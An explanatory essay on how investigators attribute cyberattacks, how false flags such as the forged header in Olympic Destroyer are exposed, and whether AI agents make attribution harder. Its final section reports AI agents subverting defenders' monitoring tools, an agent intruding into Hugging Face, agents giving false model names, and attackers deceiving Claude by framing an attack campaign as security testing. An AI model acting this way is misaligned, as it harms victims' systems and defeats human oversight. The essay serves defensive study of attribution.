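# False flags in cyberattacks and how AI affects attribution

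## How investigators work out who is behind a cyberattack

Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who carried out a cyberattack and who is responsible for it. Intelligence agencies, police forces and private security companies do this work, and governments rely on it when they bring charges, impose sanctions or consider retaliation. Attackers usually try to prevent attribution by leaving few traces. Some also plant a false flag, which is evidence meant to make investigators blame a particular other party. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics did this. Whether a false flag works depends on which clues investigators use and how much they trust each one.

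Public accusations over cyberattacks are common, even though nothing in the internet's design ties a packet of data to the person who sent it. Many writers once concluded from this that attribution was almost hopeless. *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution* (Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, 2018) examined 82 incidents between 2016 and early 2018 and found that a government, a company or a news organisation had publicly named a culprit in 70 of them. The study did not test whether the accusations were right. Its sample also overstates how often culprits are named, because it came from a list of state-sponsored incidents, and an incident rarely gets onto such a list until someone suspects a state.

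### Machine, operator and sponsor

Attributing a cyberattack can mean identifying the machines it came from, the person who operated them, or the government or organisation behind that person. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates these with an invented case. Someone breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, but George is controlling it from another computer in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's leader is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer mentioned having problems with a Defense Department facility in San Francisco.

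Investigators find the machines by tracing the connections backwards, one computer at a time. Records on the San Francisco computer show the network address of Karen's computer. Her internet provider gives investigators her name under subpoena, and a search of her computer turns up malicious software that contacts an address in Greece. Investigators can get stuck at any step, for instance if the provider has deleted its logs or the next computer is in a country that refuses to help.

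Finding the Greek computer does not put George in the chair, since someone may have stolen his password. To identify the operator, investigators need information from elsewhere. In Lin's story a US agency has infiltrated a private Chinese forum, where George asked about security at the San Francisco facility eight days before the attack. (Lin also mentions that the attacker at the keyboard could be a program that someone has set to run by itself.)

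Who sponsored the attack is a different kind of question, because even a complete account of the facts would not settle it. Greece, China, the crime group and Russia are all candidates, and Lin argues that choosing among them takes a legal and political judgement. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) reproduces a scale by the scholar Jason Healey with ten degrees of state responsibility, from a government that forbids the attack and helps to stop it to one that runs the attack with its own forces and hired hackers together. A government can deny involvement more easily when its tie to the hackers is looser.

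A system administrator who wants to stop the damage needs to identify the machine behind the attack, a prosecutor needs to identify the operator, and a government that hopes to deter the next attack needs to identify the sponsor. A false flag can lead investigators to blame the wrong government even when they have identified the right machines.

### Rid and Buchanan's three levels

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that attribution is a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They call this scheme the Q Model.

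At the tactical level, investigators work out how the intruder got in, what code ran and which servers sent it instructions. At the operational level, analysts combine these forensic findings with other information and compare competing hypotheses about what kind of attack it was and what kind of attacker could have mounted it. For example, the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, needed precise knowledge of the plant and, to test the code, centrifuges of the same expensive and scarce type, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments. At the strategic level, senior analysts and officials judge who is responsible and why they did it, weighing the damage, the likely motive and the political setting. They should also challenge the conclusions they receive from the lower levels.

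Uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from how an attack was carried out to why, and then to who was responsible. How an intruder entered a network is a narrow question, and the affected computers may hold the answer. Analysts can rarely tell a motive from code, so they must propose one and test it. Conclusions about responsibility depend even more on assumption and judgement, and are more open to bias. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to a few local Shia activists and then assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. But uncertainty doesn't always grow in this way. When the security company Mandiant exposed a group it called APT1 in 2013, it was far less certain of the hackers' real names than of their employer, a unit of the Chinese army. The group's apparent location, targets and resources all fitted that unit. Lin recounts that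 the only alternative Mandiant allowed for was a secret organisation of Chinese speakers doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

Attribution is a matter of degree, and analysts should say how sure they are. US intelligence agencies use low, moderate and high confidence, and even a high-confidence judgment may be wrong. According to Rid and Buchanan, the quality of an attribution depends on the skills and time available and on how careful the attacker was. Their best-known claim, that attribution "is what states make of it", means that governments decide how much effort a case deserves, mostly according to the damage, and when the answer is good enough to act on. A company may not investigate a harmless break-in at all.

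Grindal and colleagues object that the Q Model is more a picture of Rid and Buchanan's ideas than a model in the social-science sense. The objection is fair, because Rid and Buchanan worked from interviews and published company reports and did not measure how often attributions are correct. The model has lasted as a description of how investigators work, and *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a guide for practitioners, still uses its three levels.

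The part of Rid and Buchanan's argument most relevant to false flags is about the range of sources investigators use, which intelligence officers call aperture. In 1998 US officials discovered a long series of intrusions, later known as Moonlight Maze, into the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, universities and defence contractors. The intruders took material ranging from helmet designs to atmospheric data. The case at first overwhelmed the FBI. From early 1999 a military task force added intercepted communications and reports from human sources to the forensic data. It also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that these additional sources allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Their account rests on interviews with former members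 of the investigation, so readers cannot check the decisive evidence themselves.

Several weak sources can together make a strong case, as Lin illustrates with an analogy to radar. Suppose three radars each report a target, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. That low figure depends on independence, which clues from a single piece of malware may lack. They all passed through the attacker's hands, and an attacker who fakes one can fake the others to match, whereas an intercepted phone call is a separate source.

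### What each kind of evidence is worth

Attackers reuse servers to save money and effort, so a shared server can link two operations. Renting a server leaves registration records with the hosting company, and a server the attacker owns may reveal the attacker's location. A network address is poor evidence of nationality, because attackers route their traffic through other people's computers and may hijack an address so that an attack seems to start there.

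**Reused code** is better evidence of who wrote a tool than of who used it. Researchers linked the spying program Duqu to the makers of Stuxnet because the two shared unusual modules and Duqu's makers evidently had Stuxnet's source code, which victims could not recover from an infected machine. Such a link is hard to fake. Common tools prove little about who used them, and even rare ones can spread to other attackers. Grindal and colleagues cite EternalBlue, an attack method that the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly developed and that Russia, North Korea and Iran later exploited.

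**Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs)** are an attacker's habitual ways of working. Analysts compare them with those of known threat groups. A threat group is a set of intrusions that analysts believe to be the work of one team and track under a name such as Lazarus or Sandworm, though companies draw the boundaries of these groups differently. Imitating a whole way of working takes more effort than planting a word in a file, and an intruder using unfamiliar tools is more likely to make mistakes. But attackers read published research on themselves and other groups and learn from it, according to Securelist's *Wave your false flags!*, a 2016 summary of work at the security company Kaspersky. Matching an intrusion to a threat group also does not show which state, if any, the group works for. Analysts often decide that from targets, working hours and language, but working hours and language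 are among the easiest clues to forge.

Investigators use the hours attackers work as evidence of where they are based. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers and said their control servers were active only during weekday business hours in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. The security company CrowdStrike attributed another campaign to Russia because most of the attackers' programs had creation times within the Russian working day. Rid and Buchanan say such patterns are easy to fake, but that investigators widely use them to support what they already suspect.

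**Language.** File names, code comments and keyboard settings may point to an attacker's native language. Kaspersky's researchers found Spanish settings in a spying program called Careto, along with slang they thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Convincing slang is harder to fake than a keyboard setting, but Rid and Buchanan rate both as relatively easy to fake in a sophisticated false flag. Leaked CIA documents reportedly describe a tool, Marble, that could disguise the language of source code as Russian or Farsi.

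**Operators' mistakes** can reveal who they are. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he had used years earlier in a post containing his real name. To fake this evidence, a forger would have had to plant that post years ahead. In another case, a CrowdStrike researcher traced a hacker's nickname through registration data to a photo album, and from the pictures to a Chinese army building in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing, though staff at two rival companies were more sceptical about research into online personas. Lin points out that a state may also be careless on purpose, to let the victim know what it can do.

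**Secret intelligence.** Intercepted messages, informants and hidden access to an adversary's networks can show who gave the order, but governments are more reluctant to reveal this evidence than any other kind. After North Korea's alleged attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks beforehand. Attackers cannot falsify such evidence by editing their malware. They would have to do something much harder, such as deceiving an informant or staging a conversation.

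### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The Sony case became a public dispute for that reason. Critics found the published evidence against North Korea weak and suspected a disgruntled insider, and one security expert wanted proof that would stand up in court. China made a similar complaint in 2015, when Americans blamed it for a break-in at the US government's personnel office, calling the speculation neither "responsible nor scientific". Grindal and colleagues partly agree, arguing that there is no internationally recognised forensic procedure, so an attribution usually rests on limited evidence and the reputation of whoever makes it.

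Lin answers that courtroom standards do not govern national security decisions, which need only be reasonable given everything known. Even the International Court of Justice, in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, let a victim state rely on circumstantial evidence when another state controlled the territory where the proof was located. Lin's argument explains why a government may act on secret evidence, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe the government. Lin accepts that political pressure will force more disclosure.

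Rid and Buchanan still think governments should want to disclose more, for three reasons. First, detail makes an accusation more credible. They contrast a 2012 speech in which the US defence secretary only hinted at Iran's role in an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco with the 2014 charges against the Chinese officers, which named victims and dates. The Chinese case supports this point only partly, because the indictment contained few forensic details. Second, disclosure improves attribution, because other experts can test and extend the analysis, as many companies did with Stuxnet, and because exposed attackers leave new clues as they retreat. Duqu's operators, for example, failed to erase deleted files properly. Third, disclosure improves defence, because other organisations can look for the same servers and code.

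Since then public accusation has become routine. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* counts more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicate China, Iran, Russia or North Korea, ten of them from 2018. Rupp's *Striking the Right Balance* (2024) notes that Russia and China now publicly accuse other states too. Egloff and Smeets conclude that more public attribution is not always better. They give a full account of its drawbacks, which Rid and Buchanan treat only briefly. Publishing reveals to the adversary what the accuser can see and may close off a source, although watching the adversary react can also bring new intelligence.

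Egloff and Smeets's main case shows how much a government's ability to publish evidence depends on where that evidence came from. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car full of hacking equipment near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Six months later the Dutch government displayed the Russians' passports, their equipment and a receipt for a taxi from their barracks to the airport in Moscow. The government lost little by doing so, but Egloff and Smeets argue that such a display would have been much harder if the same knowledge had come from inside Russian military computers.

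An independent international body could in theory examine secret evidence on everyone's behalf. Microsoft and the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, have each proposed one. Grindal and colleagues also favour new institutions of this sort. Lin doubts that states would hand over their sources or accept the findings.

For now, the public mostly sees technical evidence, which includes the clues that attackers can most easily forge. The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, suggests that some false flags exploit the public's limited view of the evidence. Intelligence services have other sources and may not be fooled, but a planted clue can still raise enough doubt among voters and allies to weaken support for a response.

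## False flags and how they are exposed

A misleading clue is a false flag only if the attacker planted it and it points at someone else. That may be a particular party, such as a North Korean threat group, or a kind of party, such as criminals or activists. Investigators find plenty of misleading evidence that does not meet both conditions.

Ordinary concealment makes attackers harder to find without casting suspicion on anyone else. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that six Russian military intelligence officers rented servers through resellers, paid in bitcoin and opened accounts under invented names. Buying other people's tools can serve the same purpose. Roncone, Black and colleagues (2024) judge in *APT44* that the Russian threat group Sandworm has probably long seen criminal markets as a source of disposable tools with no immediate link to its past operations.

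A government that hires or steers outside hackers is using a proxy. Investigators who blame those hackers have identified the operator correctly but missed the sponsor. An invented group, by contrast, has no members to blame. HomeLand Justice, a supposed activist group, claimed credit for a destructive attack on Albania's government in 2022, and Google Cloud cites it as an example of the false fronts that Iranian and Russian state hackers use. Such a front is a false flag because it shifts blame to a type of culprit, in this case activists. NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, also used a false flag. It displayed a ransom note, as criminals' software does, but according to the indictment its makers could not have restored the files of victims who paid.

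Two groups may also resemble each other unintentionally because they use the same tools. Many attackers steal passwords with code from Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download, so their malware looks related.

A planted resemblance differs from a chance one only in the attacker's intention, which analysts have to infer because it isn't recorded in the file. They do this partly by asking whether the suspicious feature did anything for the attack besides mislead. A forged label inside a file, for example, serves only to deceive whoever examines it, unlike borrowed code that steals passwords.

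### The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics

On the evening of 9 February 2018, around the start of the Winter Olympics opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware spread through the computers that supported the Games. Researchers later named it Olympic Destroyer. The Olympic website went down, so some visitors could not print their tickets and seats stayed empty. Display monitors and Wi-Fi also failed. US prosecutors say the attack compromised thousands of computers at an IT supplier and the organising committee. The organisers restored their systems within several hours, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary in an online guide to international cyber law.

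The malware also disabled gates and lifts at a nearby ski resort. Kaspersky researchers examined a server at one of the resort's hotels and report in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* that the attackers deliberately released the malware there from the machine that ran the lifts.

Olympic Destroyer was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. On each machine it collected stored passwords, added them to a new copy of itself and used them to log in to other machines. A component called the wiper spent an hour overwriting files in shared folders, then deleted backups and left the computer unable to restart. The attackers had administrator accounts and could have done far more harm. The wiper destroyed only the beginning of large files, and it left the worm's components in place for researchers to find.

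Within days, researchers had found clues pointing to three countries. The evidence for North Korea included a file name, evtchk.txt, that closely resembled names in malware from a bank theft in Bangladesh. Researchers had linked that theft to Lazarus, a North Korean threat group. The wiper also erased just the first 4,096 bytes of large files. Talos, the research team at the network company Cisco, had seen this only in Lazarus malware. But both features had already been described publicly, so anyone could have copied them.

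The Israeli company Intezer pointed to China. It found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese threat group. Talos replied that the tool was based on Mimikatz, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had previously seen only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10, and Talos had no similar explanation for this match.

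Other clues suggested Russia. The worm spread in much the same way as NotPetya. It also cleared event logs and deleted backups with similar techniques, though Kaspersky found that this code was not copied and that security blogs had already discussed the commands. The worm contained fragments of a public demonstration of EternalBlue, which NotPetya had used, but it never used them. Talos could not tell whether the fragments were planted to mislead investigators or left over from an abandoned feature. Microsoft's security team announced that the worm used a related method, EternalRomance, but withdrew the statement a couple of days later.

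So many unrelated resemblances in one program were suspicious in themselves. On 14 February 2018, Recorded Future's analysts warned in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* that the mixture might be a false flag and declined to name a culprit.

### The forged header

The strongest clue pointing to North Korea was in the Rich header, a part of the file that few analysts had studied. Microsoft's standard programming tools usually add this short hidden record to the software they build. It lists the tools and versions that produced the parts of the program, and how many parts each produced. An unusual combination can identify the programmer's set-up. The header in the Olympic wiper was identical to one in malware from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus, and matched no other file known to Kaspersky, harmless or malicious.

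Kaspersky found the match on 13 February but did not announce a link to Lazarus, because the match "seemed too good to be true". Its analysts then checked the header against the program itself. According to the header, the wiper was built from three source files with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from 1998. This was true of the Bluenoroff file, but the Olympic wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it began with start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The analysts reconstructed the wiper's source code and built it with the 2010 version, which produced an almost identical program with a completely different header. The attackers had copied the North Korean header into their own file.

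A second copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. Someone had uploaded it from France to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, and its header appeared to be genuine. The makers had removed the one-hour delay before shutdown from this copy. Its recorded creation time, which could itself be false, was 10.42 GMT, well over an hour after the attack on the ski hotels. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to paste in the fake header. The US charges, published more than two years later, fit this account. Prosecutors say the attackers launched the wiper at the IT supplier at 7.42 in the evening Korean time, which is 10.42 GMT.

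The discovery disproved the North Korean link that the header had seemed to establish. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus had forged its own header badly so that researchers would clear it, but thought this unlikely. Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas the Olympic attackers used "123". North Korea also had no obvious motive, since Kim Jong-un's sister attended the opening ceremony.

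But a copied header does not show who copied it. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers used the same kind of bitcoin-funded hosting and private network services as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking threat group also known as APT28, but it could not rule out that someone was framing Sofacy too. By July 2018 its researchers had only low to medium confidence in a link to Sofacy (IT-Online, 2018).

### How Russian military intelligence was identified

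In late February 2018, before Kaspersky published its proof in March, two US officials anonymously told the *Washington Post* that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was responsible. In the story, which the Press Herald (2018) reprinted, they said the GRU had used North Korean network addresses to make the intrusion look like North Korea's work. According to an intelligence report, the GRU had access to up to 300 Olympic computers in early February. Western intelligence agencies also said it had hacked South Korean routers in January. According to the story, the unit responsible was the Main Centre for Special Technologies, which security researchers call Sandworm, but nobody had yet established whether the GRU's access had caused the disruption at the ceremony.

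Outsiders could not check any of this. Schneier (2018) objected in *Russians Hacked the Olympics* that the evidence was classified. He also doubted the suggested motive, revenge for Russia's exclusion over doping. He thought an attacker who blamed North Korea more likely wanted to upset relations between the two Koreas and the United States. Kaspersky dismissed reports based on anonymous sources as rumour. These objections were reasonable at the time, although both governments later confirmed the officials' account.

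More evidence came from parts of the operation unrelated to the forged header. Since December 2017, Olympic organisations had been receiving emails with malicious documents attached. Kaspersky connected these to the worm because a script in one document closely resembled a backdoor on a victim's network. Check Point Research's *New Strain of Olympic Destroyer Droppers* explains that analysts could then follow the attackers by looking for similar documents, and found targets far beyond South Korea. Google also had upload records from its own app store, which the forged header could not alter. Huntley (2019), in *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation*, reported that in December 2017 Sandworm had uploaded eight doctored apps aimed at South Korean users.

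On 19 October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the same GRU centre, whose military designation is Unit 74455. The prosecutors allege that the unit studied samples of Lazarus malware in the months before the attack in order to imitate them, and that two of the officers, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, wrote parts of Olympic Destroyer. A third officer allegedly used infrastructure that the attackers also used for the worm to create email accounts to deceive the Games' timekeepers. Shortly after releasing the worm, the conspirators logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of its effects.

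The UK government's *UK exposes Series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) put the probability that the GRU unit was responsible at 95 per cent or more. It added that the GRU had tried to pose as Chinese as well as North Korean hackers.

The indictment does not explain how prosecutors learned what officers in Moscow had been studying, which they could hardly have found on wiped computers in South Korea. In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the US Department of Justice thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter, several victims, the South Korean authorities and British intelligence for their help, which suggests a wide range of sources. The charges remain accusations, but they suggest that Kaspersky's tentative guess of Sofacy, also known as APT28, was close. Roncone and colleagues place APT28 and Sandworm in two units of the same GRU command, so Kaspersky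 had the wrong team within the right organization.

Britain took 32 months to accuse the GRU of the Olympic attack, compared with eight for NotPetya. The false flag may have contributed to the delay, but governments also time accusations for political reasons, and Britain has not explained the difference.

### Two borderline cases

In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its website and social media accounts. Two months later the security company FireEye said the CyberCaliphate's website shared a block of network addresses with APT28 servers. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* (2018) lists CyberCaliphate among the names associated with the GRU, though it does not mention TV5Monde. In April 2025 France's foreign ministry blamed the GRU for the sabotage.

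The public evidence in this case includes no forged code. The hackers only claimed to be someone else, but this still meets the definition of a false flag because they deliberately directed blame at a particular party. They needed the false attribution whether they wanted to protect the GRU or to frighten the French public, three months after the terrorist attacks in Paris. The propaganda could frighten people only if they believed that Islamic State was behind it.

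The case of Turla, a Russian-speaking threat group that spies on governments, is harder to classify. In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency reported in a joint advisory that Turla had obtained two Iranian spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus, and used them against its own targets, many in the Middle East. Turla also searched for backdoors that Iranian hackers had left in other people's networks and used those to get in. It broke into the Iranians' control servers and stole information about their operations. The agencies believed that the Iranians almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing.

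An investigator who found one of these tools on a computer might well have blamed Iran. But Turla had good reasons to use them other than deception, since the tools saved work, the backdoors offered ready-made access and the servers held valuable intelligence. It also ran Neuron and Nautilus alongside Snake, malware already known to be its own, which would be a strange choice if it wanted Iran to be blamed. British advisories at first presented the two tools as Turla's, and only later did investigators conclude that they were very likely Iranian, so the early confusion pointed to Turla rather than Iran. Turla may have welcomed any confusion, but the published evidence does not show that it planned it, and on that evidence the misdirection was a by-product and the case is not a false flag.

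### Why a forged clue can be so convincing

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much a clue is worth when attackers can forge it. Suppose analysts start with a 30 per cent probability that Group A carried out an attack. Group A leaves a certain marker in 60 per cent of its attacks, and the analysts find that marker. The probability that A is guilty now depends on *q*, the share of other attackers' operations that show the same marker. By Bayes' rule,

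P(A is guilty, given the marker) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × *q*)

| How often other attackers show the marker (*q*) | Probability that A is guilty |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 30% | 46% |

In 1,000 cases matching the middle row, A is responsible for 300 and leaves the marker in 180 of them. Others are responsible for the remaining 700 and leave it in 35. The marker therefore appears in 215 cases, and A is responsible for 180 of those, or 84 per cent.

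A forger exploits the gap between the true value of *q*, the rate at which others show the marker, and the value analysts assume. If analysts think others almost never show the marker, they will report near certainty that A is guilty. But if forgers have pushed the rate up to 30 per cent, A is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, given the same marker. A forged clue therefore misleads most when analysts think forgery is rare. At a rate of 60 per cent, the marker would not be evidence for or against A, and above that it would be evidence in A's favour.

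The Rich header was a clever choice because almost nobody expected anyone to forge one, and this one matched only Lazarus. Now that analysts know such headers can be faked, even a genuine Lazarus header is weaker evidence.

Planting several clues works only on analysts who treat them as independent. Suppose a second marker is also present in 60 per cent of A's attacks and 5 per cent of everyone else's. Finding both markers raises the probability of A's guilt from 84 to 98 per cent if they are independent, but leaves it at 84 per cent if they always appear together.

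### The false flags nobody has found

Researchers can study only the false flags that have been exposed, and those are the ones that failed. A successful false flag is recorded as an ordinary attribution to the wrong party. If any of the public accusations that Grindal and colleagues counted rests on an undetected forgery, it looks just like the others.

It is risky to conclude from Olympic Destroyer that careful analysis will usually expose a forgery. Kaspersky detected this one because the copied header did not match the program. If the attackers had built the wiper with Visual Studio 6, that mismatch might not have existed. Kaspersky suggested that the attackers may have wanted to see how researchers reacted and learn to make a better false flag.

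The lack of known successes also does not mean that there are many hidden ones. A forger has to keep every planted detail consistent without knowing which ones investigators will check, and one mismatch can expose the forgery. To estimate how often false flags succeed, researchers would need a set of attacks whose real culprits became known from other sources, such as defectors or captured records. They could then count how often the original investigators had blamed the party the attackers meant to frame.

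## Whether AI makes attribution harder

The argument that AI makes attribution harder rests on three claims. The first is that AI helps attackers imitate other groups. According to US prosecutors, Russian officers studied Lazarus malware in the months before they imitated it in an attack on the Olympics. AI might do much of that work for attackers who lack a military intelligence agency's staff. The second claim is that attackers who use the same AI come to look alike, and the third is that automated attacks leave fewer witnesses. These claims need separate evidence because imitation would lead investigators to blame the wrong attacker, whereas similarity and missing witnesses would keep them from identifying anyone.

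### Imitating a particular threat group

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested whether an AI agent (a model connected to tools that let it act by itself) could reproduce the habits of known threat groups. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 one of five profiles: the Russian groups APT28, APT29 and Sandworm, the Chinese group APT41, or Lazarus. Each profile was a few pages of instructions drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups known to use them. The agent then attacked one of two practice networks, modelled on a company and on a pair of critical organisations, while a second agent, running on one of two models, defended it. They ran 20 experiments, one for each combination of profile, network and defending model.

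All ten attacks on the company network succeeded. The study's main result is that 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques the agent used in these attacks appear in the assigned group's public profile. The share was lowest for Lazarus (21 of 38) and highest for APT29 (33 of 41). Balassone and colleagues conclude that false flags become "trivially accessible to any actor with model access".

The percentages do not support that conclusion, because the researchers compared each run only with the profile they had assigned. A match with Lazarus is evidence of Lazarus only if the same run matches other groups less well, and much of what the agent did would match any of the five. The paper's appendix lists more than a dozen techniques that all five groups share, such as running commands through Windows's own tools. The researchers also name a distinctive way of stealing or reusing passwords for each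 of APT28, APT29 and APT41, but in their results each one appears under at least one other profile. They ran no attack without a profile, so it is unclear how much of the match came from the instructions.

Another of their measures suggests the opposite. Across the experiments, the agent used only 4 to 34 per cent of the techniques that its assigned profile included and the networks allowed. Balassone and colleagues write that the resulting footprints are too generic and bear "little resemblance" to the profiles. A preliminary repeat with different agent software gave figures of 55 to 80 per cent for APT28 and APT29, which suggests that the main result is not specific to one set-up.

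The agent also left out much of what a false flag needs. It used no custom malware and did not tamper with the traces it left, a practice known as anti-forensics. The Sandworm profile mentioned the planted clues in Olympic Destroyer, but the paper describes no run in which the agent planted any. The researchers did not show the traces to human analysts, so they have not tested whether an investigator would mistake the agent for a real group. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which supplies cybersecurity AI to governments and has a commercial interest in the subject, although they declare no competing interests.

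Trend Micro, a security company, tested whether a language model could rebuild malware from published reports. The model produced similar code, but someone with programming skill still had to correct it. This still makes imitation easier, because correcting a draft takes less work than starting from scratch.

A model working from a report can copy only what the report describes. Kaspersky recognized the forged header in Olympic Destroyer because it did not match the rest of the file, and a copy made from a published description would probably have similar mismatches. AI therefore weakens clues that security companies have published more than those that investigators have kept private. A forger could also use a model to look for mismatches before an attack, but neither test examined this.

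### Attackers that look alike

The evidence that the agent behaved similarly across groups is stronger. In all 20 experiments, it began by scanning the network, listing the services on it and trying to guess passwords, whichever group it was supposed to imitate. An investigator who saw only these first steps could not have told the supposed Lazarus from the supposed APT29. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agent also took over the defenders' monitoring tool, a tactic that appears in none of the profiles.

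When attackers use similar methods, it is harder to identify the culprit, but no other group is framed, because a careful investigator who finds only methods common to every group will report that the culprit is unknown. Shared programs such as Mimikatz already make attackers harder to tell apart. AI agents may extend this problem from attackers' tools to their whole way of working.

It is hard to judge how far this holds outside the laboratory. The five supposed groups were all one model with the same tools and orders, facing the same weaknesses, which made similar attacks more likely. Human intruders often begin by scanning too, and the researchers did not compare the model with human teams or other attacking models. Real groups can choose different models and bring their own malware.

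Some attackers are adopting the same ready-made software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers advice on intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks, AI agents built to test network security. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google has also seen two open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

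If methods become less informative, investigators may have to rely on weaker clues. Google's analysts, for example, believe the attack in Otto's headline is the first that AI ran from start to finish without a human involved, and they called the hackers Russian-speaking because of Russian comments in the code. One comment was an instruction to put the access keys for "auto-exploitation" in a configuration file and not in a chat. A working instruction is somewhat better evidence than a word that serves no purpose, but anyone can have a language model write fluent Russian comments. Even slang, which Kaspersky's researchers once treated as a sign of a native speaker, has become easier to fake.

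Google named neither a group nor a state, and this clue could not have supported naming either. Data on the hackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites, which fits many possible culprits. The automation did have one advantage for investigators, since Google's researchers found, according to Otto, that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

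*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 samples of AI-related malware. Only 12 had appeared on customers' protected machines, so such malware was still rare on real computers. Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose makers probably wrote part of it with AI. Seven of these versions, all from a single week in January 2025, still contained the names of the developer's project files, an ordinary kind of trace that writing code with AI had not removed.

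The count could be too high or too low. Unit 42 included malware that only used an AI brand as bait, so some of the 12 have little to do with AI. But its data from customers' machines end in June 2025, well over a year before Google described the automated attack. A count of malware files also misses an agent that runs on the attacker's own computer and uses ordinary tools against the victim.

### The model provider as a witness

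Hackers working in a team have colleagues, suppliers and contacts, any of whom may talk or make a mistake. In Lin's invented case, the operator gave himself away by asking a question on a forum. An attacker who hands the work to an AI agent needs fewer people, so there are fewer who could expose the attack. But if the agent's model runs on a company's servers, that company can see the attacker's account and requests, which could provide new evidence.

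In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and found that hackers were using its model Claude to do most of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations. It disclosed the campaign that November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could see evidence that the victims could not, including how the hackers had passed the operation off to Claude as defensive security testing.

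Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published little evidence. Its report did not include the network addresses or file signatures that other companies would need to look for the same intruders, and it did not explain how Anthropic had linked a set of accounts to the Chinese state. Outsiders therefore had to trust a private company, as they had to trust the United States government when it blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony.

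The objection concerns what Anthropic published. A provider's private records may still be very good evidence because, like secret intelligence, they are independent of the malware. But an account leads towards an operator, who may have opened it with a stolen identity, and it may contain nothing about a sponsor. Providers also have reputations to protect, and are sometimes involved in the incident themselves. In the summer 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, the intruder was an agent belonging to OpenAI.

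Attackers can keep an AI provider from observing them by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When the model runs on the attacker's own computer, no company sees the requests or can close the account. The writer Kang Lee made this argument in September 2026, and it is correct about the provider. It is the strongest argument that AI makes attribution harder, because investigators lose evidence that a forger could not have tampered with. However, they did not have this evidence before AI either. Compared with that time, they lose only the evidence from the people whom the AI agent replaces.

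Some attackers will keep using hosted models. The system in Google's fully automated case combined models on the hackers' own machines with frontier models, the most capable available, so a provider may have records of part of the operation. Attackers who run everything themselves can still be careless. In one campaign, Unit 42 learned which model and agent software an attacker was using from session logs the attacker had accidentally left exposed.

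### Identifying the software behind an attack

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the model behind an attack using only what the attacking agent sends to its target. The researchers built decoy services baited with passwords and keys, then let agents running 15 different models attack them. To get the bait from two of the decoys, an agent had to name the model it ran on and write short texts, such as an entry in an operator's log.

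In 89 per cent of runs the agent gave its real name, usually before any false one, but in about a third of runs it gave at least one false name. Thirteen of the 15 models used the name of the same retired version of Claude. The researchers therefore discarded retired and placeholder names and took the first name that remained. If no name remained, they compared the agent's writing with samples from known models. Together, the two methods identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs.

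The names account for most of that accuracy. Using the writing alone, the method was right in 36 to 54 per cent of runs. That is far better than the 7 per cent expected from guessing among 15 models, but too low to base an accusation on.

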